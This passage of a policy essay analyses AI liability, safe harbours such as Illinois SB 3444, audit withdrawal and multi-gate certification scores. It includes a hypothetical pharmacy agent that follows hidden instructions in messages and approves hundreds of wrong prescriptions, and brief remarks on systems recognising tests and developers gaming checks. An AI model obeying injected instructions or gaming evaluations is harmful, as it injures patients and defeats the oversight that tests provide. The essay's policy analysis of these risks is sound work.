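A serious incident may mean that the test missed something. Saparning would let regulators suspend or revoke a certificate after an incident, and also when evidence proves inaccurate, the system changes beyond its approved scope or the regulator raises its thresholds. Suspension is the better first step after an incident, because the incident may be unrelated to the test. For example, if a model sends a payment to the wrong account, that doesn't show that its biological weapons evaluation was wrong. After suspending the credit, the regulator could have 30 days, for example, to restore, narrow or end it.

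California's signed law has no procedure for withdrawing an audit after an incident, though the state must develop procedures for suspending its designated auditors over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or poor records, according to the text on GovBuddy. A procedure for withdrawing audits is less necessary under this law because an audit is only evidence, and a court can give a discredited audit no weight. The lack of such a procedure would be much more dangerous in a law that offered a full defence.

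Withdrawal can also discourage honesty. Let $q$ be the chance that someone else exposes a fault, $F$ the fine and $V$ the value of the credit the developer would lose. If the developer reports the fault itself, it pays a reduced fine $f$ and loses credit worth $v$ while it makes repairs. Reporting costs less than silence if

$$f + v < q(F + V).$$

Suppose the fine is $10 million, the credit is worth $20 million and the chance of exposure is 20 per cent. Staying silent about a fault then costs a developer $6 million on average. If reporting the fault led to permanent withdrawal of the credit, the developer would lose $20 million even without a fine, so it would keep quiet. If reporting led to a $1 million fine and a short suspension costing $2 million, it would be cheaper than silence. A silent developer might still repair the fault, but other developers with the same problem wouldn't hear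 about it.

A developer should receive this protection only if it reports the fault promptly, before anyone else exposes it, and repairs it by a deadline, which the Texas defence for self-discovered violations doesn't require. A developer that keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it should lose the protection. The protection should cover fines and regulatory credit but not claims by injured people, who didn't choose to forgive the developer.

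### What an injured person can still prove

In court, credit can give a developer full immunity, a rebuttable presumption that it took care, or a piece of evidence that the court may weigh. These differ in how much they weaken the developer's reasons to prevent harm. Suppose a $3 million repair would remove a 10 per cent chance of $100 million in injuries. The repair is worth making because it would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will make it if injured people have more than a 30 per cent chance of recovering their losses. The chances in this table are invented.

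| Legal effect of the credit | What the injured person has to prove | Chance of recovery | What the repair saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | Carelessness that caused the injury | 60% | $6 million |
| Evidence a court may weigh | The same, in spite of a good audit | 50% | $5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | The same, after producing evidence against the presumption | 35% | $3.5 million |
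| Full immunity | An exception such as intentional misconduct | 2% | $0.2 million |

With these numbers, the developer makes the repair in every case except immunity. If the repair cost $4 million, the developer would not make it under the presumption either. The middle figures depend heavily on whether injured people can see the developer's records. A developer that cites an audit in court should therefore have to disclose the full report, including the unfavourable parts.

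SB 3444 is also odd because it covers only the largest disasters. If a model seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion of damage, the victims could sue for carelessness under ordinary law. If it injured 100 people in one of the ways the bill covers, they would have to prove that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. At $1 million per person, the developer could owe $99 million for the smaller disaster and nothing for the larger one. Concern about ruinous damages would justify limiting the total much better than it would justify removing liability as the number of victims grows.

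### One model under two kinds of pass

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells an online pharmacy an AI agent that answers questions about prescriptions. After three months, an upgrade lets the agent approve repeat prescriptions itself. After six months, someone sends it messages with hidden instructions, and it approves hundreds of wrong prescriptions that make some patients seriously ill.

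A permanent pass would let the developer sell the agent without further outside tests and with immunity except for intentional misconduct. The conditional pass in this example covers one version of the agent and its tools for a year, allows release in stages and counts only as evidence in court.

| Step | Permanent pass | Conditional pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes its tests | The pharmacy offers it to every customer at once | The pharmacy starts with a small group and expands if the results are good |
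| Month 3: the upgrade | The pass carries over to the new version, and no outsider tests it | The old version stays in use while outsiders test the new one |
| Month 6: the incident | The pass remains valid and patients can't sue for carelessness | The regulator suspends the credit, and patients can sue |
| Afterwards | The developer can keep selling the agent without a retest | The developer repairs the agent and has it retested before the credit returns |

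The retest in month 3 would prevent the incident only if the testers tried hidden instructions. If they didn't, the upgrade would probably pass, and patients could become ill under either scheme. Under the conditional pass, patients could still claim compensation, and the developer couldn't rely on the old result for its repaired agent.

Suppose also that one of the developer's engineers sees the agent follow a hidden instruction in month 5. Under the permanent pass, the developer would probably still be immune even if it carelessly ignored the warning. Under the conditional pass, it could report the fault, return to the old version and pay a lower fine, which might prevent the incident a month later. If it ignored the warning, the patients could use the engineer's account in court.

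Under the conditional pass, a developer that upgrades its agent monthly would spend $12 million a year on retests if each cost $1 million, and patients would wait longer for useful features. The pass might also delay an urgent safety repair, because changing the agent would end its credit. The regulator could allow such repairs immediately and require a retest afterwards.

### Several gates instead of one score

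Saparning's certificate would depend on five scores between 0 and 100, for risk, alignment (whether the system does what people intend), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, each score would have to reach its own threshold, so a developer couldn't use strengths in some areas to hide a weakness in another. For example, a system that scored 95 on four measures and 40 on control would average 84, which would pass a rule requiring an average of 80 but fail one requiring at least 80 on every measure.

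For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also meet the threshold. A control score of 84, give or take 6, would fail a threshold of 80 because the true value could be as low as 78. This rewards the developer for running more trials, though extra trials don't help if the system recognises the test.

The formula also has a mistake, or at least a gap. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a minimum score, taken literally, would favour dangerous systems. He presumably means a scale on which higher scores are safer.

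How well several gates prevent false passes depends on how independent their evidence is. Suppose that safe systems pass each of five gates 95 per cent of the time, and unsafe ones 30 per cent. If errors at each gate are independent, only 0.24 per cent of unsafe systems pass all five, but 23 per cent of safe ones fail at least one. If all five scores come from the same set of tests and every system either passes all five gates or fails all five, 30 per cent of unsafe systems pass, as with a single gate. Several gates also make gaming little harder when a system falls short on only one part, because the developer needs to game only that part.

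Saparning argues that separate gates and locked evidence files prevent gaming, but he doesn't test this. Each file has a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, which makes later tampering detectable but doesn't show that the contents were true when someone recorded them. A false pollution reading from Gujarat, for example, would still have had a valid fingerprint.

The gates would be more effective if each relied on a different kind of evidence. Outside attackers could try to disable the shutdown controls, inspectors could request activity logs without warning, and the alignment score could include a review of the model's behavior in real use. A developer could still try to game each check, but a single trick would be less likely to defeat them all.

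### Whether to give credit at all

Saparning also expects certification to produce "regulatory lock-in" and economic rents, which he presents as strategic advantages. Critics of credit fear this kind of capture. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that the main sponsor of SB 813, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Under the bill's March 2025 draft, applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry.

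A certifier's interest in the scheme doesn't make its arguments wrong. Fathom and the early bill's other supporters argue that voluntary certification needs a reward. This argument is strongest for small companies that no law requires to test, and weaker for the few largest developers, because the law can require them to test. Brundage and colleagues also suggest incentives that take nothing from injured people, such as audit requirements for government suppliers and explicit insurance cover for AI risks.

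OpenAI defended SB 3444 on grounds of cost and access. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company told Wired the bill's approach reduces serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI's June blueprint stresses the legal certainty that a single set of federal rules would provide, but it also opposes "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI could reply that SB 3444 does not create a blanket safe harbour because it excludes reckless developers. Khan objects that the blueprint doesn't specify whether following the federal rules would be a safe harbour or merely evidence of care.

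Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, because reckless developers would still be liable. Law professors Anat Lior of Drexel University and Gabriel Weil of Touro University made more precise criticisms. Lior told Munis that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. He is also one of the many contributors to Brundage and colleagues' report, and supporting audits is consistent with opposing immunity as the reward for them.

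Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The group commissioned or ran the poll itself, and few people would favour an exemption for any industry if asked in those terms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has a stronger objection, which is that immunity makes injured people bear losses that others caused and gives companies less reason to be careful.

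Opponents of immunity may still favour other kinds of credit. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier models to undergo testing and for the government to block or reverse releases that fall short, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Passing would then earn a developer permission to release its model, which most developers would value more than a defence in court. That permission need not prevent an injured person from suing the developer.

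Even weak credit can give customers false assurance, because they may read a good audit as a government endorsement. California's law requires the state to publish a statement that its audit criteria don't endorse any AI system. This requirement is sensible, but few customers will probably read the statement.

Credit can help keep costs proportionate. Khan warns that audits and pre-release tests could become a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to build frontier models. A $1 million test is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Lighter duties for clearly weak models and public money for testing would both reduce this burden without requiring immunity for the harm a model causes.

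### Fixed duties and full liability

One alternative is to give every large developer the same duties whatever its test results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*). The federal FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write risk plans, report incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

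Under fixed duties, a low score brings no reward, so developers have less reason to seek one, and no large developer can opt out. The drawback is that a developer with a harmless model does as much paperwork as one with a dangerous model. Varying the duties with what a system can do, as the FRONTIER Act would, avoids this but brings back part of the incentive to understate a model's ability.

The other option is to let injured people sue without any safe harbour. A discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft in October that would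 also make it easier to sue AI developers.

Under strict liability, developers have one less reason to avoid looking for dangers, because they no longer need to fear that a test report will count against them in court. A developer is liable whether or not it knew of a fault, so finding the fault early can only help it avoid the harm. The injured person still has to show that the model caused the injury, which could be difficult after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

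Liability also deters too little when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a 1 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage. The precaution would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only $200 million in expected liability, and it has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion. An immunity such as the one in SB 3444 would reduce even that incentive, but full liability would still leave it far too weak, so the law would have to require the precaution directly.
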